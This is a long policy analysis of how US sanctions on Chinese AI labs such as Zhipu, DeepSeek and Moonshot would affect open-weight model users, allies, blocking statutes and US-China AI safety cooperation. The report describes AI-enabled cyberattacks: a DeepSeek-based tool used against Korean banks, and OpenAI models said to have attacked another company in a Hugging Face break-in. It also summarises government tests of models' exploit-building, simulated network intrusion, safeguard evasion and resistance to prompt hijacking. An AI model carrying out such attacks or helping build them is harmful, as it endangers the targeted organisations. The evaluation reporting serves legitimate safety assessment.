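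Most of these measures concern where data goes, so they do not cover downloaded weights. In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products and online services but exempted its open models if people ran them locally with no contact with the company's servers. The European Commission's research centre takes much the same approach. It is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for access or licences, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. The Commission does not plan to use the models in its daily work.

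Restricting an app does not stop people from using the underlying model's weights. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in a joint report on Chinese AI. The South Korean privacy regulator's dispute with DeepSeek had no bearing on that attack, and a US listing of DeepSeek would have had little effect on it, because the model was already in circulation.

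### A German manufacturer's position

A hypothetical pump maker in Bavaria runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers to search manuals and write software, and has never paid the developer. It sells $50 million of pumps a year in the United States, has a small factory in Ohio and borrows from a German bank.

| The company wants to… | If Commerce lists the developer | If the Treasury freezes its assets | If Washington adds secondary sanctions |
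|---|---|---|---|
| keep running the weights in Bavaria | Lawful | Lawful | No clear ground for a penalty, but the bank may ask questions |
| download the next free model | Lawful | Lawful | Low risk |
| let the Ohio factory use the weights | Lawful | Probably lawful, but no court has decided | The same as under a freeze |
| pay the developer in euros for support | Lawful | Lawful if no American person or bank takes part | The company could itself face sanctions |
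| pay the developer in dollars | Lawful | A New York bank would block the payment | The same, with the added risk of sanctions |

If the United States adds a foreign AI developer to the Entity List, a German company with a factory in Ohio need only avoid sending the developer items subject to American export controls. An asset freeze does not bind the German company itself, but it binds the Ohio factory and any American manager in Germany, who could not approve a payment to the developer. The Treasury can also penalise a foreigner who causes an American to break the rules, for instance by hiding the developer's name from a bank in New York.

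A company in a third country that runs a sanctioned developer's free model may face objections from its bank before it hears from any official. Loan agreements often require borrowers to promise that they do not deal with sanctioned parties, and a bank facing the threat of secondary sanctions may not care much whether the company pays the developer or only runs its free model. An American customer might ask for a similar promise. The company could truthfully answer that it has no dealings with the developer, but it might find it easier to change models.

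Switching away from DeepSeek would cost the company little. If it processes 100 billion tokens a year, it would pay $24,000 for DeepSeek's model and $160,000 for Anthropic's at the June prices. The $136,000 difference is under 0.3 per cent of its American sales, and a free European or American model might cost less than Anthropic's. A managing director would probably not risk the American business for that saving. But a Bavarian company that sold only in Europe and borrowed from a local savings bank would have little reason to give it up, and US officials would not know that the company had the model file.

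### The EU blocking statute

The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996, when the US Congress threatened foreigners who did business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the American sanctions laws listed in its annex. It also lets them recover damages from those who cause them losses by applying those laws, and keeps EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. A company that would be seriously harmed by obeying the statute can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions. Each member state sets its own penalties for violating the statute.

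After President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the European Commission added the revived American sanctions to the annex of the EU blocking statute, which forbids EU companies from complying with the laws it lists. Large companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a big gas project, and Siemens and the Danish shipping line Maersk wound down their business there. EU trade with Iran fell by about three quarters between 2017 and 2019. France, Germany and Britain set up a payment channel called INSTEX so that companies could trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

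The leading judgment on the EU's blocking statute concerned Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. In November 2018, shortly after the United States reimposed sanctions on the bank, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone contracts of the bank's Hamburg branch. The Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States. Bank Melli sued, and in December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the statute applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply with the sanctions. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying the sanctions listed in the statute, it has to prove that it had another reason.

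That part of the ruling strengthened the statute, since outsiders have difficulty proving a company's motives. But the court also held that a national court need not restore the contract if doing so would cause the company disproportionate losses, although the company's failure to ask the Commission for permission to comply with US sanctions counts against it. In 2023 a lower EU court upheld such a permission, which the Commission had given to Clearstream, a German securities depository, without hearing from the Iranian-owned shareholder whose dividends were at stake. A company that faces large enough losses can therefore often comply with US sanctions lawfully.

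The pump maker would gain little from these measures. The annex to the EU blocking statute dates from the disputes over Cuba and Iran, so it would not cover a new American order against Chinese AI developers until the Commission added that order. The Commission would probably be less willing to confront Washington for a Chinese lab accused of fraud than it was in 2018, when it was defending the Iran nuclear agreement that Europeans had helped to negotiate.

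Even if it did so, the statute would be hard to apply to open weights. Bank Melli could sue because it had a contract, but a developer whose model the pump maker had downloaded for free would have no contract to restore. The pump maker could also say that it had found a better model, which would usually be plausible in this industry. The statute would matter more to a European host that had signed a commercial agreement with Moonshot.

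German law forbids companies from signing declarations that they are boycotting another country, unless the UN, the EU or Germany has imposed matching sanctions. A promise to avoid one sanctioned lab is probably too narrow to count as a boycott declaration, but a German pump maker might well break the law if it agreed to an American customer's demand to use "no Chinese AI".

### Chinese countermeasures

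One of China's two main legal defences against foreign sanctions is the set of blocking rules its Commerce Ministry issued in January 2021. The rules cover foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, such as American sanctions on buyers of Iranian oil. A Chinese company affected by such a law must report it within 30 days. The ministry can then forbid compliance with the law, and a Chinese company can sue anyone who complies anyway and causes it a loss.

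The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 fits an AI developer better, because it covers foreign measures against Chinese companies themselves. It forbids any organisation or individual to carry out or assist with such measures when China considers them discriminatory. A company harmed by a breach can sue in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze the property of those responsible, refuse them visas and bar Chinese companies from dealing with them. Regulations issued in March 2025 specified further penalties, including limits on trade, investment and access to data.

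China's most visible response to an American blacklist in 2026 came on 22 June, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba and others to its list of Chinese military companies, when Beijing announced measures against 56 American entities. It barred government purchases of goods made by 46 of them, mostly defence contractors and their affiliates, and placed the other ten, including Teal Drones and USA Rare Earth, under an export ban. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, the ban forbids anyone in any country to supply the ten with dual-use items of Chinese origin. A German motor maker that passed controlled Chinese magnets on to Teal Drones could therefore break Chinese law, much as a Malaysian company can break American law by passing on Nvidia chips.

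Arnold & Porter observe that Beijing chose industries that had little trade left with the United States, and think it did so to avoid escalation. That restraint might not hold if Washington targeted a leading AI developer. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that on 27 July, after Bessent's threat, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially harmed Chinese interests. Such statements are routine, but the June measures were narrow and left Beijing plenty of room to go further.

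Multinationals can break one country's rules by obeying another's. American law, for example, presumes that cotton from Xinjiang involves forced labour and bars its import. In 2024 China began investigating PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, for boycotting Xinjiang cotton, and in February 2025 it put the company on its list of "unreliable entities", which exposes PVH to limits on trade and investment.

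A Bavarian pump maker with a factory in Suzhou might pay a Chinese lab to predict when the factory's machines will fail. If the US Treasury froze the lab's assets and threatened foreigners who kept paying it, continuing to pay would risk the company's access to dollars and American customers. If the company cancelled, the lab could sue the Suzhou subsidiary, and Chinese officials could restrict its business in China. Cancelling might also be an offence in Germany if the EU had added the American order to the annex of its blocking statute. The company would probably ask the Treasury for a licence or let the contract expire without explanation. If the factory had instead run the lab's free weights on its own computers, it would have no contract to cancel and nobody to pay, so the American and Chinese governments would have much less to punish.

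### Britain and Huawei

Britain's treatment of Huawei is the best evidence that American sanctions can change an ally's policy. In January 2020, after more than a year of American lobbying against the company, the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of each 5G network, but kept it out of the core. Officials thought they could manage the risk, partly because British specialists had been inspecting Huawei's products for about a decade.

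In May 2020, the US Commerce Department cut Huawei off from the foreign factories that made its chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its products around unfamiliar parts, and that the Centre could therefore no longer vouch for future equipment. On 14 July, the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. It expected this decision and an earlier one that year to cost up to £2 billion in total and delay 5G by two to three years.

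The timing strongly suggests that the chip rule mattered, and the government gave it as the reason. Ministers also faced other pressure. Dozens of Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March, and the pandemic and the crackdown in Hong Kong had hardened opinion against China. The rule may have given ministers a respectable technical reason for something they were already inclined to do.

The technical reason mostly does not apply to weights that a company has already downloaded. Huawei's customers needed spare parts, software fixes and new equipment for years, but the research centre in Brussels can keep testing its copy of the model without any help from DeepSeek. British inspectors lost confidence because sanctions would change what Huawei delivered. A downloaded model stays the same after its developer loses its suppliers, and anyone with a record of the original file's fingerprint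 can check this. A sanctioned lab might train its next model on worse chips, but that would make the model weaker rather than less trustworthy.

The argument does apply to users who need the next model. A European software company that plans to keep upgrading to a Chinese developer's new releases depends on that developer's money, chips and willingness to publish. That willingness is already in doubt. According to The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026), Alibaba released its new Qwen flagship without the weights in November 2026, three months after promising to publish those of the previous one. The decision followed Chinese government warnings about the risks of AI, so sanctions do not explain it. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* warns that Beijing could lock out Europeans who rely on cheap Chinese technology.

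An allied government might therefore advise companies against building long-term products around a sanctioned developer, as Britain did with Huawei. It would have a much weaker reason to order them to delete a model that works. Because switching models costs little, companies could follow such advice, but they could also wait until the supply stopped.

### Would sanctions push countries towards China?

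Those who expect countries to comply with US restrictions usually point to banks and manufacturers that left Iran, while those who expect countries to move closer to China are thinking of poorer ones that buy a whole system, including data centres, cloud services and chips. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that a speaker named Weinstein warned at a June panel of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which countries come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American technology. A country that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips in its own data centre relies far less on Chinese infrastructure than that.

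So far, the clearest push towards Chinese models has come from an American restriction on American models. A June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide. Officials later withdrew the order, but the episode deeply affected how European companies think, according to the Financial Times, as quoted by Huxiu. At that month's G7 summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned Trump and American AI executives about the damage if the United States could cut off access overnight. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order undermined the administration's campaign to export American AI. Sanctions on a Chinese lab would probably provoke a milder reaction because they would not cut Europeans off from an American product, but they could still strengthen the impression that Washington decides which models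 other countries may use.

Washington may soon formally tell 35 countries that they cannot belong both to Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with chips, minerals and AI, and to rival initiatives. In August 2026, TechCentral carried a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter saying this to the countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (Lazarus, 2026) lists Japan, Australia and South Korea among the recipients. President Xi Jinping had launched a competing organisation in July, and Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send it or whether it might change the text first.

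Most close allies would probably accept those terms, since they have more to gain from American chips and military protection than from a seat in Xi's organisation. But the letter as reported is about membership, so a government could comply while its ministries and companies kept using Chinese model weights.

Responses to sanctions would probably differ more by company than by country. Banks, large exporters and hosts with American customers would mostly comply, and some would drop even the free models. Universities, small firms and businesses with little American trade would keep using them. Governments outside the American alliances would have little reason to intervene. Sanctions could also strengthen the Chinese system that Weinstein described. If hosts in Singapore and Paris stopped offering a sanctioned model that was too large for most users to run, some of those users would move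 to a Chinese cloud company that still offered it. They would then send their data to China, which they had avoided by using a local host.

European critics of Chinese models accept that dependence on the United States is a problem but doubt that relying on China would solve it. Küsters, in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, concedes that the models are cheap, nearly as good as American ones and a form of insurance, but still considers the choice of partner a basic question of security. His concern is stronger for a developer's future releases, technical help and cloud services than for a model file that a European laboratory has tested and keeps on its own machines. The House committees' report offers some evidence for this concern, quoting researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

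### American open models

The United States could also offer foreigners a free model that they prefer. Treasury Secretary Bessent argued for this in September 2026, when he told Congress that the country needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Two weeks earlier, Congress had advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of those from adversary countries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (Global Times, 2026), a commentary from Chinese state media, attributed the bill to American anxiety.

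In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees asked the administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to national computing resources. 何 reports that they also wanted federal agencies to buy such models, in the hope that private customers would follow. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for developers who publish their weights.

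The chairmen's report found that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted, and these measures respond to that gap. American companies publish some good open-weight models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron, which Siemens uses. But in October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to 何. Cheap computing for American developers might help, but they would still earn more by selling access to their best models, which is their main reason for keeping them closed.

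A strong American open model would address Macron's complaint better than any promise of continued access, because the US government could not switch off a copy that a French company had already downloaded. Some of the plan's supporters may not see that as an advantage. In July, Senator Cotton's office (2026) published a letter in which he said he wanted foreign customers to build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". A French official who read that might decide to keep models from several countries available.

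American open models could win users from Chinese developers without sanctions, and companies such as the Bavarian pump maker could switch to them at little cost. But these models would not limit the worldwide spread of capable weights.

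## Effects on AI safety cooperation

Nobody can recall published model weights, so safety depends heavily on what a developer does before releasing them: how it tests the model, which requests it trains the model to refuse, and whom it warns if something goes wrong. American and Chinese specialists have discussed these practices in joint research, at conferences, in standards bodies and, more recently, through their governments. Each kind of sanction restricts these contacts differently.

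| Kind of cooperation | Entity List entry | Asset freeze | Federal use ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Mostly lawful if the partners intend to publish; sending the developer private code needs a licence | Mostly forbidden without a licence | Matters only if a federal partner runs the product |
| Conferences and journals | Lawful if open to the public | Exchanging finished papers is probably lawful; fees and services may need a licence | No effect |
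| Technical standards | Lawful for less sensitive technology, under a special exception | No general exception | No effect |
| Incident warnings and test results | Anyone may publish or receive them; private technical details sent to the developer may need a licence | Receiving a free warning is probably lawful; helping the developer fix the fault is not | A federal tester may need an exception to run the model |
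| Government talks | Lawful | Lawful | No effect |

An asset freeze has the least certain effect on safety cooperation, because the effect depends on how the Treasury distinguishes information from services. In 2003 the Treasury told the IEEE, an engineering society based in New York, that editing papers from Iran was a forbidden service. It reversed that position the following year.

### Huawei's reviewers and the standards exception

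In May 2019, days after the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. TechNode (2019) reports that the IEEE feared "severe legal implications". Chinese scientists protested, and on 2 June the IEEE readmitted the reviewers. According to the South China Morning Post, the US government had confirmed that export controls did not apply to the IEEE's publishing.

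Guidance from IEEE (2019) shows that an Entity List entry still allows much public technical exchange. Employees of listed companies could speak at public conferences, submit and review papers, and join technical email lists with public archives. But IEEE left members to consult their own lawyers about private technical discussions, which would include warning someone privately about a dangerous flaw.

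Standards bodies had a similar problem, since their members exchange unpublished proposals. Some American companies held back from meetings that Huawei attended, which risked giving Huawei more influence over the standards. In June 2020 Commerce wrote an exception that let them share less sensitive technology with Huawei to develop a standard, provided that the standards body intended to publish it. Commerce extended the exception to the rest of the Entity List in September 2022. If Commerce listed Moonshot, the company's engineers could still help write an international standard for testing AI models, but the exception would not cover an American engineer's private warning to Moonshot about a flaw in K3.

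### The NeurIPS dispute

A similar mistake in 2026 did more lasting damage. On 23 March NeurIPS, one of the most important academic conferences in AI, stated in its submission handbook that American law required it to reject papers from sanctioned institutions, according to a blog post, *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). Senior researchers resigned from their roles, Caixin Global (2026) reported, and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and stop counting NeurIPS papers when it assessed their work.

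The NeurIPS organisers backed down within days. The Transmitter reports that their website had linked to a Treasury page covering more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. They changed the link to a list of sanctioned people and companies and said they welcomed papers from "all compliant institutions and individuals". The broader page probably included lighter measures unrelated to conferences, such as the ban on buying SenseTime's shares.

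The corrected policy still excludes institutions under full sanctions. A researcher at Zhipu can submit a paper, because the company is only on the Entity List. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets, the company's researchers would probably be unable to submit papers, including papers on safety.

Some Chinese researchers drew a broader lesson, including a member of the NeurIPS organising committee who wrote on a Chinese social network, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others" (The Wire China, 2026). Chinese researchers have good alternatives to NeurIPS. Authors based in China wrote 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, another American society, published in 2025, double their share in 2020. The share of papers co-written by Chinese and American researchers has been falling for years, so neither this dispute nor Zhipu's listing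 started the decline.

### What Zhipu promised and what it published

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework setting the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

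Commerce listed Zhipu on 16 January 2025, less than four weeks before the Paris summit, and Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing a safety policy. Despite the timing, there is good reason to doubt that the listing was the cause. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in 2025, and none was Chinese. The companies without one included MiniMax, which had signed later and was not on the Entity List, and the French company Mistral.

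Zhipu's technical reports show a similar pattern. Its reports on GLM-4, in 2024, and GLM-4.5, in the summer after the listing, both gave scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model recognises harmful or unethical behaviour. By June 2026, its safety reporting had gaps. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main tester of AI models, found that the company had reported no results for the model's cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

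DeepSeek is a rough comparison for Zhipu, because Commerce had not published DeepSeek's listing. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades developers on safety, gave both companies an F in July 2025 and a D that December. The grades favor Western practices, such as publishing a voluntary policy, and may undervalue what Chinese law already requires. Still, if the listing had made Zhipu much more secretive or careless, its grade would probably have fallen behind DeepSeek's.

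Other Chinese developers have also published some safety work. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of safety commitments. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, helped write a framework for managing severe risks in July 2025, and DeepSeek included safety tests of R1 in an article in *Nature* in September 2025. None of this can be traced to an American listing, and neither can Alibaba's recent decision to keep its new flagship model closed, which followed warnings from Beijing.

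### Testing a model without its maker

The US government has learned a good deal about Chinese models without help from the companies that made them. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with Nvidia chips, sending nothing to Zhipu's online service. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Zhipu's published scores.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 and several American models the same tasks. One benchmark, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs, and awards points for turning each flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

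The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used known tricks to get around its refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. It resisted all of the publicly known hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in an email or document so that a model working for one person obeys another.

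Later that July, before Moonshot had released K3's weights, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested the model's cyber abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scores K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

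The two institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This means that a model now free to download can sometimes attack a small, poorly protected network by itself, once someone has given it a foothold. It does not mean that K3 could break into a well-run bank, because the simulated network had no defenders and a deliberate way in.

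CAISI had already tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. It estimated that V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). Of the three developers, only Zhipu was on the Entity List when CAISI tested its model. The listing made no difference to what CAISI could do once the weights were public.

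But independent testers such as CAISI can only guess what the developer trained the model on, which dangerous abilities it noticed during development and what it plans to release next. Timing matters even more. The institutes published their K3 results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, but they had to use a hosted version and could run only a selection of tests on it because of how it was hosted. Testers need the developer's consent to test a model thoroughly before release, when a bad result could still change the decision to publish.

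The July 2026 order against DeepSeek's products appears to apply to CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. Unless CAISI obtains an exception, it might be unable to test DeepSeek's next model.

### Talks between the governments

The US and China resumed talks on AI risk in the same months that the US was threatening and punishing Chinese companies. They held the first round as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

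Trump and Xi adopted the idea during Xi's visit to Washington that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. The July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models attacked another American company, shows why a definition is needed. Chinese officials might well want to hear about such an event, which American officials might consider a domestic matter.

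Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. By 28 November, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a similar statement limited to nuclear weapons.

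The two governments also disagree about international AI governance. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

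The talks have continued despite sanctions. In October Washington froze the assets of the five companies in the Google trade-secrets case and published the DeepSeek order. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry condemned both, but in the same statement asked the United States to "make good use of" the AI dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead in the same week as new American limits on chips. None of these measures hit a leading Chinese developer as hard as an asset freeze would, so Beijing's patience with them is weak evidence of how it would react to one. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the chip limits could still strain relations. The leaders are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

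### What critics of listings fear

Critics argue that sanctions punish the companies most worth talking to. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to join an international safety pledge when it launched, and the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List eight months later. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign and have not been listed. A manager at another Chinese lab could reasonably conclude that signing earns no goodwill in Washington. Publishing frank test results might look even worse, since US officials could use an admission that a model is good at hacking as evidence against the company.

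Losing personal contacts also matters, because engineers who have met at conferences know whom to call when a model behaves strangely, and whether to believe the answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency, and the same is true of laboratories. The IEEE and NeurIPS disputes suggest that organisations will often cut off more contact than the law requires, and that Chinese institutions may retaliate by withdrawing. Correcting the legal mistake took days in both cases, but persuading a Chinese funding body to pay for travel again may take much longer.

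The Commerce Department accused Zhipu of helping to modernise China's military, and if that is true, a safety pledge cannot excuse it. If a government spared every company with a good safety policy, many companies would soon write one to avoid being listed. But Commerce published little of its evidence, so other labs cannot tell which conduct to avoid, and this makes the listing a weaker deterrent.

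### The case for pressure

Supporters of sanctions can answer that there was little cooperation to lose, because it consisted mostly of signed commitments. Zhipu never published the framework it had promised, and it released GLM-5.2 without reporting tests of the abilities that worry governments most. American officials learned about those abilities by downloading the model. A listed company also still has access to open conferences and published research.

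The second part of the argument is that sanctions give Washington something to bargain with. A Chinese lab gains customers and prestige by releasing a powerful model quickly, and it suffers little of the harm if a criminal in another country misuses the model. Sanctions relief would give the lab a stronger reason to wait than goodwill alone, and Washington could offer it in return for outside testing, a delay before release or a promise to keep the most dangerous models closed. Supporters can also point to the autumn of 2026, when China kept negotiating under growing pressure. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the accusations of theft.

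The first part of this case is fairly convincing for an Entity List entry. Zhipu's record shows no clear loss of safety work after January 2025, and outsiders can measure much of what they want to know from the weights. The argument is weaker for an asset freeze, which would restrict joint research and might shut a lab's researchers out of conferences.

The bargaining argument is weaker. No American listing of a Chinese developer has specified a safety measure that would bring relief, and the negotiators left chip controls out of the September talks. China may have kept talking because it wanted the dialogue anyway, or because of the trade truce. A bargain with one lab would not bind its rivals, so an understanding with Beijing that covered all Chinese labs would do far more to limit the spread of dangerous model weights.

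### What it has taken to get off a list

A company on the Entity List can apply in writing for removal, but the committee must approve it unanimously. The departments are free to tell a company what would persuade them, and they have sometimes done so.

The best precedent is Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment. Commerce listed it in February 2024 because the Egyptian government had used its products to censor news and monitor activists, and removed it that October. By then Sandvine had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more, had brought human-rights experts into its leadership and had promised 1 per cent of its profits to defending internet freedom. The conditions for removal concerned the conduct that had led to the listing, and outsiders could check most of them.

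ZTE's case shows why it matters to check that a company keeps its commitments after it is delisted. Commerce removed the Chinese equipment maker from the Entity List in March 2017, after it pleaded guilty to breaking sanctions on Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. A year later Commerce found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and cut it off from American suppliers under a different order. To have that order lifted, ZTE had to pay another $1 billion, replace its board and accept Commerce-chosen compliance officers for ten years. The Treasury also kept supervising the Russian aluminium company Rusal after lifting its freeze in 2019. Rusal's main shareholder gave up control, and the company agreed to regular audits and reports.

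Some removals from the Entity List are diplomatic trades. In November 2023 Commerce delisted a Chinese police forensic institute that it had accused of involvement in abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing agreed to act against the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl. A similar deal could exchange a developer's removal for a Chinese commitment on AI. It would give the developer little reason to behave well, because the decision would depend on its government.

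### Could safety be a condition?

Outsiders would have to be able to measure any safety condition. Just Security proposes testing standards that any model, Chinese or American, could pass, covering hidden backdoors and resistance to hijacking, among other things. It adds that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close. That is too sweeping, given that GLM-5.2 withstood the known hijacking attacks, but the model would probably fail any sensible standard because it readily helps build cyberattacks.

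Refusing harmful requests is a poor condition to set for an open model, because users can remove the refusals after downloading it. It would be more useful to require a developer to give independent testers a month with each major model before publishing the weights, and to keep the weights private if the model crossed an agreed threshold. Zhipu already promised most of this in Seoul. Beijing might not let American officials examine an unreleased Chinese model, so the testers might have to come from a third country such as Singapore.

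Whether a developer could get off the Entity List by agreeing to safety conditions would depend on why it was listed. If the Pentagon believes that Zhipu helps the Chinese military, better safety testing will not change its vote on removing the company. Safety conditions would be more relevant if Commerce had listed a developer because its releases posed a significant risk. The current rules probably allow such a listing, but no Chinese developer has been listed on that ground.

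Commerce could take a smaller step than removing developers from the list by writing an exception, much like the one for standards work, that lets Americans privately warn a listed developer about dangerous flaws in its models. The exception could cover the details needed to reproduce and fix a flaw but exclude help with making the model more capable. Engineers would sometimes struggle to separate the two, because a fix can also improve a model. But the current rules discourage warnings even when a flaw puts American users at risk, and Commerce took 13 months to fix the comparable problem for standards work.
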